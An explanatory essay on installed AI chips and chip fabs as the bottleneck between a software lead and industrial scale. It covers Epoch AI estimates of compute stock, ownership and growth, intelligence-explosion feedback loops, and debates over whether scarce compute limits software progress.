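# Installed AI chips and chip factories as the link between a software lead and industrial scale

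## How AI chips connect better software to physical production

AI chips are the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. An AI system is software, and its owner can copy the files in minutes, but every running copy uses chips that somebody had to design, manufacture, install and connect to power. Chips therefore link progress in software to the slower work of physical production, and people who study how AI might transform the world economy disagree about how much that matters.

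Suppose a laboratory trains an AI that is as good at AI research as the laboratory's best people. The laboratory would want millions of copies, all at work on the next AI. How many it gets is a matter of division:

*number of copies = computing power available for running models ÷ computing power that one copy uses*

Better software shrinks the second quantity. Raising the first takes chips.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the AI trends research group Epoch AI in October 2025, gives a rough estimate for one company. It estimates that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022. That hardware could produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's daily output would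 equal that of 80 million "digital workers". But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. (Dividing the hardware's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000.) These workers could do only what GPT-5 could do, which excluded much of what people do at work.

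The hardware has grown a lot since then. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027 and estimated how many agents those chips could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. They found that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it needs less computing power per agent.

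### Stock, flow and the unit of account

The stock of AI chips, or installed compute, is the total computing power of all working AI chips at a given time. The flow is the computing power of the new chips that manufacturers deliver in a quarter or a year. A laboratory that wants to run more copies of its AI today has to use chips already in the stock, while the number it can run next year depends heavily on the flow. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a survey of this research by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, about half of all AI computing power comes from chips less than a year old. This follows almost directly from the growth rate, because if a stock doubles in a year and few chips wear out, about half of it is new at the end of the year.

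Newly made chips matter much less over a few months. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI projection that the world's stock of roughly 20 million AI chips will double about every nine months. At that pace, the stock grows by about a quarter in three months.

Chips differ widely in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), for example, uses the unit to add up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The unit compares theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, networking and software, which can matter a good deal. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which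 raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, and a count of H100e would miss most of that difference.

### Three feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a still better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Most later writers pictured an AI rewriting its own software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that AI could also speed up its own progress in two other ways, both through hardware.

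Davidson and colleagues measure all three loops in effective compute, which treats a tenfold gain in software efficiency as equal to a tenfold increase in computing power. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They call their figures very rough.

| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one round | Room for growth in effective compute | Odds that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
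|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, ways of using a trained model | About 3 months to train a new model | About 12 factors of ten | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | About 6 factors of ten | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 5 factors of ten, on energy captured on Earth | About 80% |

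The software loop begins in earnest when AI does all the research and engineering at a leading laboratory. Each round takes three months, the time needed to train a new model. Some improvements come much faster, because engineers can fine-tune a finished model or give it better tools and prompts. The twelve factors of ten come from a comparison with people. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations to train, whereas a human learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching the brain's efficiency would account for five factors of ten, and they guess that seven more are possible beyond that.

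80,000 Hours gives an example of what this loop could do on a fixed set of chips. In recent years, more efficient algorithms have roughly tripled the number of models the same hardware can run every year. If AI researchers made three years of such progress in one, 10 million digital workers would become about 270 million on the same chips. Another year of growth in chip production at the recent rate would double that number.

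In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns onto them. The chips improve while the number of factories stays the same. A new design can go into production within weeks, but producing it in large numbers takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months, and Davidson and colleagues infer from this that factories would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. A laboratory that wants new chips only for its largest training run could have them sooner. ASML's improvements take even longer to arrive because the new machines must be built and installed. Davidson and colleagues expect about a hundredfold improvement from the current kind of chip. A millionfold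 improvement would mean approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for an ordinary irreversible computation.

Once existing fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, reach full capacity, making more chips of the same quality requires more fabs. In a complete chip production loop, robots would mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the fabs. The extra chips would train better AI, which would design better robots. Today people do this work, and it is slow. TSMC chief executive C. C. Wei told investors in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with "no shortcuts", SemiWiki reports. By his figures, a fab started today would reach full output in three to five years.

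Much of the next few years' supply is therefore already under construction. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way worldwide. One new fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start mass production in the first half of 2027, and a second there a year later. Some extra output can come sooner from existing buildings, where TSMC is converting tools from an older manufacturing process to make more of its 3-nanometre chips, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

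Whether a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much each doubling of effort yields. If doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, the laboratory can run more than twice as much AI research on the same chips, and the next doubling comes sooner than the last. If the yield is less than a doubling, each round takes longer. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which explains why the odds of acceleration are close to even. Chip technology has done better, with about five doublings in computing power per dollar for each doubling of investment in hardware research. But that investment includes equipment and experiments as well as thinking, and AI would at first multiply only the thinking. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as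 many robots and fabs, so any improvement in the robots pushes the yield above a doubling unless scarce raw materials limit it. All these odds ignore regulation and conflict.

So the faster a loop is, the more likely it is to stall. Software is the fastest, while chip production is the slowest but, on these estimates, the hardest to stop once robots can run it.

### Why chip production comes last

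Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the three kinds of work in order of their time lags, shortest first. Software research happens entirely on computers, inside the companies that build AI, so those companies can watch their own staff at work and generate the training data themselves. They also have the strongest reason to automate software research first, since it produces results fastest.

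Chip research is mostly thinking too, but much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice at firms outside the AI laboratories, and little of it is recorded as data. The tasks are more varied, and engineers often need a physical experiment to learn whether an idea works.

Chip production also requires physical labour at every step from the mine to the finished wafer. If AI automated most of those steps, people would still have to do the rest, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress. Even if AI mastered software and chip design at the same time, it would go through several rounds of software improvement before the first large batch of better chips arrived.

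Davidson and colleagues think a large software explosion could shorten the lags in later rounds by producing new technology, including faster ways to build a fab. In the fastest of their scenarios, the hardware loops speed up before the software loop has visibly slowed.

### Software, full-stack and industrial explosions

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through AI improving AI software alone, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A full-stack intelligence explosion requires three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs and expands chip production. Davidson and colleagues describe a middle case in which AI improves both software and chip technology while humans still run the factories. Adding up the room for improvement in each loop, they estimate about 12 factors of ten for the software explosion, 18 for the middle case and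 23 for the full stack, or about 32 if the full stack could eventually draw on all the energy the sun emits.

The industrial explosion is a broader process still, in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical production as a whole grows at an accelerating rate. Economies today cannot grow this way because they can use their output to buy more machines but not a larger population, and a second factory adds little if there is nobody to staff it. 80,000 Hours cites economic modelling in which a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 lifts growth in total output to 30% a year. But Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that while software spreads almost instantly, each robot needs physical components and a factory to assemble them. Fabs belong to this wider industry, which supplies their machines, chemicals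 and electricity.

This matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts from a few months to about two years, and a slow one lasts many years. Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff of minutes or days, as imagined in older writing, is very unlikely because computing power is limited and training a model takes months.

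They also conclude that the owners of existing chips and algorithms would control a software explosion, so it would most likely happen in the United States. A full-stack explosion, they argue, would depend on many more groups, including chipmakers, miners, builders and energy producers. Countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would therefore have a larger role.

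The argument examined here is that chips and the factories that make them might decide the outcome of a fast takeoff, even if manufacturing in general did not. Software can change in weeks, while existing fabs deliver chips over months. New fabs take years, and most other industry, with its mines, power stations and machine works, grows more slowly still. A fast takeoff could therefore be over before anyone has built much. A country or company with a software lead, meaning better algorithms, training methods and trained models, would have to use it on the chips already installed and those that existing fabs deliver in the meantime. A rival with far more shipyards, steelworks and car plants could not turn them into AI chips in time.

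## How many AI chips are installed and who controls them

Chip companies rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they have sold, so researchers estimate the stock from company accounts, prices and remarks to investors. Epoch AI keeps its estimates in an open database of chip sales, which it updated on 24 November 2026.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else and reports the most about them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers start from Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, which came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. They split it between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divide:

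*chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price of that model*

The price is the least certain part of the estimate. Analysts and journalists report different figures, large buyers get discounts, and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so some of its revenue comes from other components. For 2025, Epoch AI uses a range of $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or the similar H200.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The total numbers of chips nearly match, but a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Epoch AI's estimate of computing power is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures.

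Other makers reveal less. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and pays the chip company Broadcom to have them made. Epoch AI estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's accounts, and estimates the price of the chips by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the parts. Its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips relies on one company statement about volumes and on the size of the data centres that house them. It has only outside analysts' estimates for Huawei.

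Epoch AI converts all these chips into H100e by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most of the resulting 90% intervals is about twice the lower end. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but fewer were running. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, and the finished servers must then be shipped to a data centre and installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay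 between sale and use is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. So 4 to 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, and even a takeoff lasting only months would benefit from that backlog.

### Growth of the flow

Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles every nine months. This estimate replaces the seven-month doubling time that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave in January 2026.

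Growth has probably slowed less than the change between the January and October figures suggests. The January figure covered the whole stock since 2022, which grew 3.3 times a year according to Epoch AI. That period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in the rush that followed ChatGPT. The October figure covers only additions and starts in 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

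When sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock of chips doubles as fast as sales do. Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, a nine-month doubling time gives about 40 million sold by the end of September 2026 and 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation could be low, because Epoch AI expected in May that the stock would roughly triple over 2026, to 60 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom delivered about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e. All makers together had sold only about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025.

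### What growth implies about the age of the stock

Let *F* be the current flow, expressed as a yearly rate, and let it grow by a factor *g* each year. Then *t* years ago the flow was *F* ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. If no chip ever retires, the stock is the sum of all past deliveries:

*stock = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> F g<sup>−t</sup> dt = F ÷ ln(g)*

A year ago the same formula held with a flow *g* times smaller, so the stock was *g* times smaller too. Those chips are the ones now more than a year old. The rest arrived in the last twelve months:

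*share less than a year old = 1 − 1/g*

| Yearly growth of flow (*g*) | Stock, in years of current flow | Share less than a year old | Growth of the stock over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 50% | 41% |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | 60% | 58% |
| 3.3 | 0.8 | 70% | 82% |

The world's stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that pace, it equals about 1.1 years of production at the current rate, and 60% of it is less than a year old. 80,000 Hours gives a somewhat lower share, half.

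The formula agrees with the sales data. Sales of 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 equal an average yearly rate of 16 million, and growth within the quarter would have raised that to about 18 million by the end of December. Dividing by ln(2.5) gives a stock of 19.6 million, close to Epoch AI's 20 million. The stock had tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of it was new, a larger share than the formula implies.

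If an owner bought no chips for a year, its share of the world total would fall by 60%, even if it kept all the chips it had. Over three months, its share would fall by only about a fifth. A head start in installed chips is therefore worth less the longer the competition lasts.

### Retirement

Epoch AI does not subtract worn-out chips from its total. It estimates that chips typically last three to six years and argues that retirements hardly change the total while sales grow so fast. The arithmetic supports this. If sales grow by a factor of *g* each year and every chip works for exactly *L* years, the retired fraction of all chips sold is *g*<sup>−*L*</sup>. At *g* = 2.5, that is 6% for a life of three years and 0.4% for a life of six.

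Random failures matter a little more, because they also affect new chips. If a constant fraction *d* of working chips fails permanently each year, the stock becomes *F* ÷ (ln(*g*) + *d*). A failure rate of 5% a year would lower the total by about 5%, and a rate of 10% by about 10%. Both effects are much smaller than the error in the sales estimates.

Owners may also switch off chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Based on the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts of data centre equipment, while a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system accounts for about 2,090 watts and delivers 2.53 times as much computing. A company with plenty of Blackwell chips but no spare power could get about 75% more computing out of a building by replacing its H100s with them. But the hourly price of renting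 an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, which gives owners a good reason to keep old chips running.

Retirement would matter far more if new deliveries stopped. If chips last three years, a stock that had been growing 2.5 times a year would lose 10% of its computing power in the first year without deliveries, 36% by the end of the second, and all of it by the end of the third. With a six-year life, it would lose only about 2% in the first two years. Most of the stock would therefore keep working through a takeoff of a year or so even if production stopped completely, but the uncertainty about lifespan becomes important in a longer one.

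### Owning, renting and using

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100e, and Meta about a tenth. The remaining 29% belongs to smaller cloud companies, some AI developers, Chinese firms and many others. (By location, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.)

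In a separate dataset of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that private companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a company as the owner of the chips it controls, even where outside investors own part of the data centre or lenders hold it as collateral. Many owners rent their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

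Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many AI chips five leading laboratories were using in December 2025. The last column compares each median estimate with the 16 million H100e that were probably running then.

| Laboratory | Computing power used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
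| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converts that capacity into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix for the years in which OpenAI expanded. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity, and OpenAI had reasons to bias that number.

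Together the five laboratories used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock. If installation takes half a year, so that only 12 million were running, the share rises to about half. The other chips are used by smaller AI developers and for recommending posts and advertisements, running open-weight models (which anyone can download), generating images and video, and working on problems in biology and robotics.

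The laboratories also use much of their computing power to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development. That left roughly 0.9 million H100e for making better AI, about 5% of the total running worldwide. Even the best-supplied laboratory could therefore have increased its research computing power many times over without anyone making new chips, if it had gained access to chips that others controlled.

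### How one project could gather more chips

The quickest way for a laboratory to get more research computing is to reassign the chips that serve its customers. OpenAI could roughly double its research computing this way, without a new contract or new hardware, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. It also could not redirect the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Those machines may amount to another quarter of OpenAI's fleet.

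Laboratories inside large companies have a bigger reserve. Google probably had about 4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, about 2.5 times what DeepMind used. But about half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include businesses using Google's own Gemini models and outside firms such as Anthropic. Google would have to break or buy back some contracts to use that capacity itself. Meta rents out no chips and would face fewer such obstacles, but it would have to take chips from the systems that choose what its users see, which bring in most of its revenue.

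A laboratory can also rent chips from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built for itself, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter as much capacity as Anthropic had been using a few months earlier. Because the chips were already running, the deal could add capacity much faster than building a new data centre.

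Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 and a share of Colossus 2 costs up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone would cost about $5 billion a year at the price of about $1.95 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic in 2024. The share of Colossus 2 explains some of the difference, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. Long contracts make such deals harder to find. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips for several years at a time, and a competitor cannot get those chips until the contract ends or OpenAI agrees to give them up.

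Over a year or more, the better route is to buy a larger share of new chips. A buyer that took every new chip for twelve months would end up with 60% of the world's stock, and one that took a quarter of them would add 15% of the world's stock to its existing holdings. The cost would be enormous, because world spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI illustrates a slower shift, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. They would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Competition of this kind concentrates chips too slowly to decide the outcome of a takeoff that lasts months.

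A government could move faster than the market because it can override contracts. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other orders. The Act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so it could plausibly reach cloud computing. Orders to the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips would in principle cover all of their chips, but some are abroad, where another government might object. Oracle, for example, had about 84,000 H100e on the Indonesian island of Batam in the spring of 2026.

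A project can use the chips remotely, so nobody would have to move them, but engineers would need time to adapt the software. OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia chips, and code tuned for those does not run well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium without further work. My rough estimate is that reassigning chips within one laboratory would take days and a forced merger of several companies' fleets would take weeks or months, but there are no measurements from such a merger.

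### Limits set by distance

Chips spread across many sites can easily run many copies of a finished model, because the copies exchange little data. Separate experiments, which make up a large part of AI research, can also run in separate places. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of its models.

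Training one large model across several sites is harder. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, and then all the groups combine their results before taking the next step. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and each site must send two bytes per parameter, each site sends 16 trillion bits per exchange. A link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds to send them. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips are idle more than half the time.

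Engineers can build faster links between sites, compress the results, send them during the next calculation, or let each site take many steps between exchanges. Taking many steps can make training less efficient because the sites' copies of the model diverge. A project that controlled half of the world's chips could therefore use nearly all of them for experiments and for running its AI, but might not be able to use them all in one training run.

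The size of the largest single site therefore matters in its own right. Epoch AI projected that the largest, Colossus 2, would reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. That is only about 3% of all the computing power sold by then, but eleven times what the largest site had in September 2024. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than the total stock. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1 million H100e each in the autumn of 2026.

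Epoch AI projects that Goodnight, a Google DeepMind data centre, will be the first site to reach 2 million H100e, in October 2027, and that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. A laboratory that wanted a much larger training run before then would have to link several sites.

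## What a software leader can do with the chips already running

A laboratory whose AI can do AI research has three main uses for its chips: running more AI researchers, testing their ideas, and training new models. If the number of chips is fixed, using more for one job leaves fewer for the others.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how OpenAI divided its chips in 2024 and guessed how a leading company would divide its own at the end of 2027. He wrote the forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year.

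| Use | 2024 | End of 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating artificial training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Experiments grow the most. Dean expected automated researchers to have more ideas than the company could test, so he used only 6% of the chips to run the researchers. A larger workforce would have left too little computing power for its experiments.

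The 2024 column is shaky. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Epoch AI counted all training that did not directly produce a released model as experiments, so that category includes much of what Dean calls training. But both estimates predate a large shift in how OpenAI uses its research compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

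### How many AI workers the chips can run

The number of AI workers depends on three quantities:

*AI workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker*

Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100s could produce 19 trillion tokens a day, which is about 460 tokens per second per chip. Suppose a laboratory sets aside 100,000 H100e, about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, for AI researchers. At 450 tokens per second each, they would produce 45 million tokens per second. The number of researchers this supports depends on the work each one has to do.

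| Assumption about one worker | Tokens per second per worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks as fast as a person, at 380 words a minute | 8.3 | 5.4 million |
| Does an hour of human work each hour, using 100,000 tokens | 28 | 1.6 million |
| Does an hour of human work each hour, using 1 million tokens | 278 | 160,000 |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 on software tasks. Even 160,000 is far more than the staff of any AI laboratory, and each of these AI workers runs around the clock, about four times the weekly hours of a full-time employee. The estimate assumes that a model good enough to do research costs no more to run than OpenAI's models did in 2025, but a larger model could easily cost several times as much.

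A chip's output also depends on how fast each copy of the model has to run. To produce a token, a chip reads the model from its memory, along with a record of what each copy has been working on. If it serves many copies at once, it can read the model once and produce a token for each of them. Dean gives an example of a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected in 2027, each with the memory speed of 200 H100s. In the slow arrangement, each chip holds the model (5 terabytes) and the records of 440 copies (11 terabytes). It can read 720 terabytes a second, so it reads all 16 terabytes 45 times a second. The 1,000 chips then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each.

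In the fast arrangement, each group of ten chips shares one model and serves only ten copies, so 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies. Each copy generates 1,350 tokens per second, 30 times faster than before, but the chips' total output falls by a factor of about 15. A leader in a hurry might accept this for some of its researchers, because some research steps must be done in sequence and running more copies does not speed them up.

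### What a tenfold gain in efficiency buys

For running models, a tenfold gain in software efficiency is as good as having ten times as many chips, so the 100,000 chips in the example would do the work of a million.

Running more copies of an AI helps much less with tasks that the AI cannot yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology: AI does more research per unit of compute, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and nothing can replace that tenth, even unlimited copies make the whole job at most ten times faster.

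Making a model cheaper to run also leaves the cost of training unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include two kinds of efficiency in their fuller model, one for running AI models and one for training them. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability in the main phase of training falls by two-thirds every year. After a tenfold gain in training efficiency, a laboratory could retrain its current model for a tenth of the price, or spend the full price on a better one.

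For experiments, the benefit depends on how large they have to be. A test that compares two designs at a fixed level of ability becomes ten times cheaper. But suppose an idea needs testing at close to the size of the laboratory's next big model. The laboratory will spend its whole training budget on that model, however efficient its methods are, so a full-size test costs as much as before. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a ratio:

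*frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ compute of the largest training run*

If a laboratory has 600,000 H100e for research and its largest training run takes 200,000, it can run three full-size tests at a time, both before and after the tenfold gain. The factor *x* is the number of times smaller researchers can make a test and still trust the result. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 3,000 tests at a time.

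Some improvements may also work only on large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that training efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. At the extreme, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could keep discovering better algorithms without being able to benefit from them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because computing power was growing, which made those methods the ones worth finding. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

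### Whether scarce compute halts a software explosion

Many researchers doubt that AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They argue that machine learning depends on experiments, which need computing power. Once a lab has made its experiments as efficient as it can, adding researchers helps little. New ideas also get harder to find, so progress would eventually slow.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other:

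*R = [aK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>*

Here *R* is research output, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, with each set to 1 at the start. The weight *a* measures how important compute is at that point. The number *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are interchangeable. If *ρ* is negative, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. As labour grows without limit, *L<sup>ρ</sup>* shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling:

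*R<sub>max</sub> = a<sup>1/ρ</sup> × K*

With *a* = 0.5 and compute fixed at its starting value, the formula gives these multiples of the original research output:

| Research labour | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No ceiling |

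An Epoch AI post used one estimate, from American factories, of how easily labour and capital replace each other, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4. If AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress at most about six times faster, and that pace would fall as ideas ran out.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster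 if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one.

Davidson also argues that laboratories would change how they work. Estimates of *ρ* are higher over long periods, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could concentrate on research that needs little compute, such as better tools for existing models, and cut failing experiments short, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable options.

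Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, shows how large such savings would have to be. A 2,500-fold speedup could come from combining four improvements, each of which would be remarkable on its own: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and using one twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment.

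Davidson settles on a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, largely because he finds a low ceiling implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would surely make progress more than ten times faster, and probably more than 30 times. This is the weakest part of his case, since it relies on judgment about a situation nobody has observed. He also says that *ρ* makes little difference within this range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the table the difference is already threefold at 1,000 times the labour.

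His overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that AI software improves at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite any shortage of compute. At past rates, that is somewhat less than two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A smaller acceleration is more likely. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%.

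The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight *a*, which gets less attention than *ρ*. If laboratories spend efficiently, *a* equals compute's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds for OpenAI. With that value of *a*, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at *ρ* = −0.2 and from 4 to 2.3 at *ρ* = −0.5.

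A large compute share can stop an explosion even without a ceiling. At *ρ* = 0, if compute stays fixed, only labour can grow, and it makes up a third of the research input. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide the returns to software research by three, which brings all their estimates below the one-for-one rate needed for acceleration. The same division would cut the estimate that Davidson and colleagues used for the software loop from 1.2 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort to 0.4.

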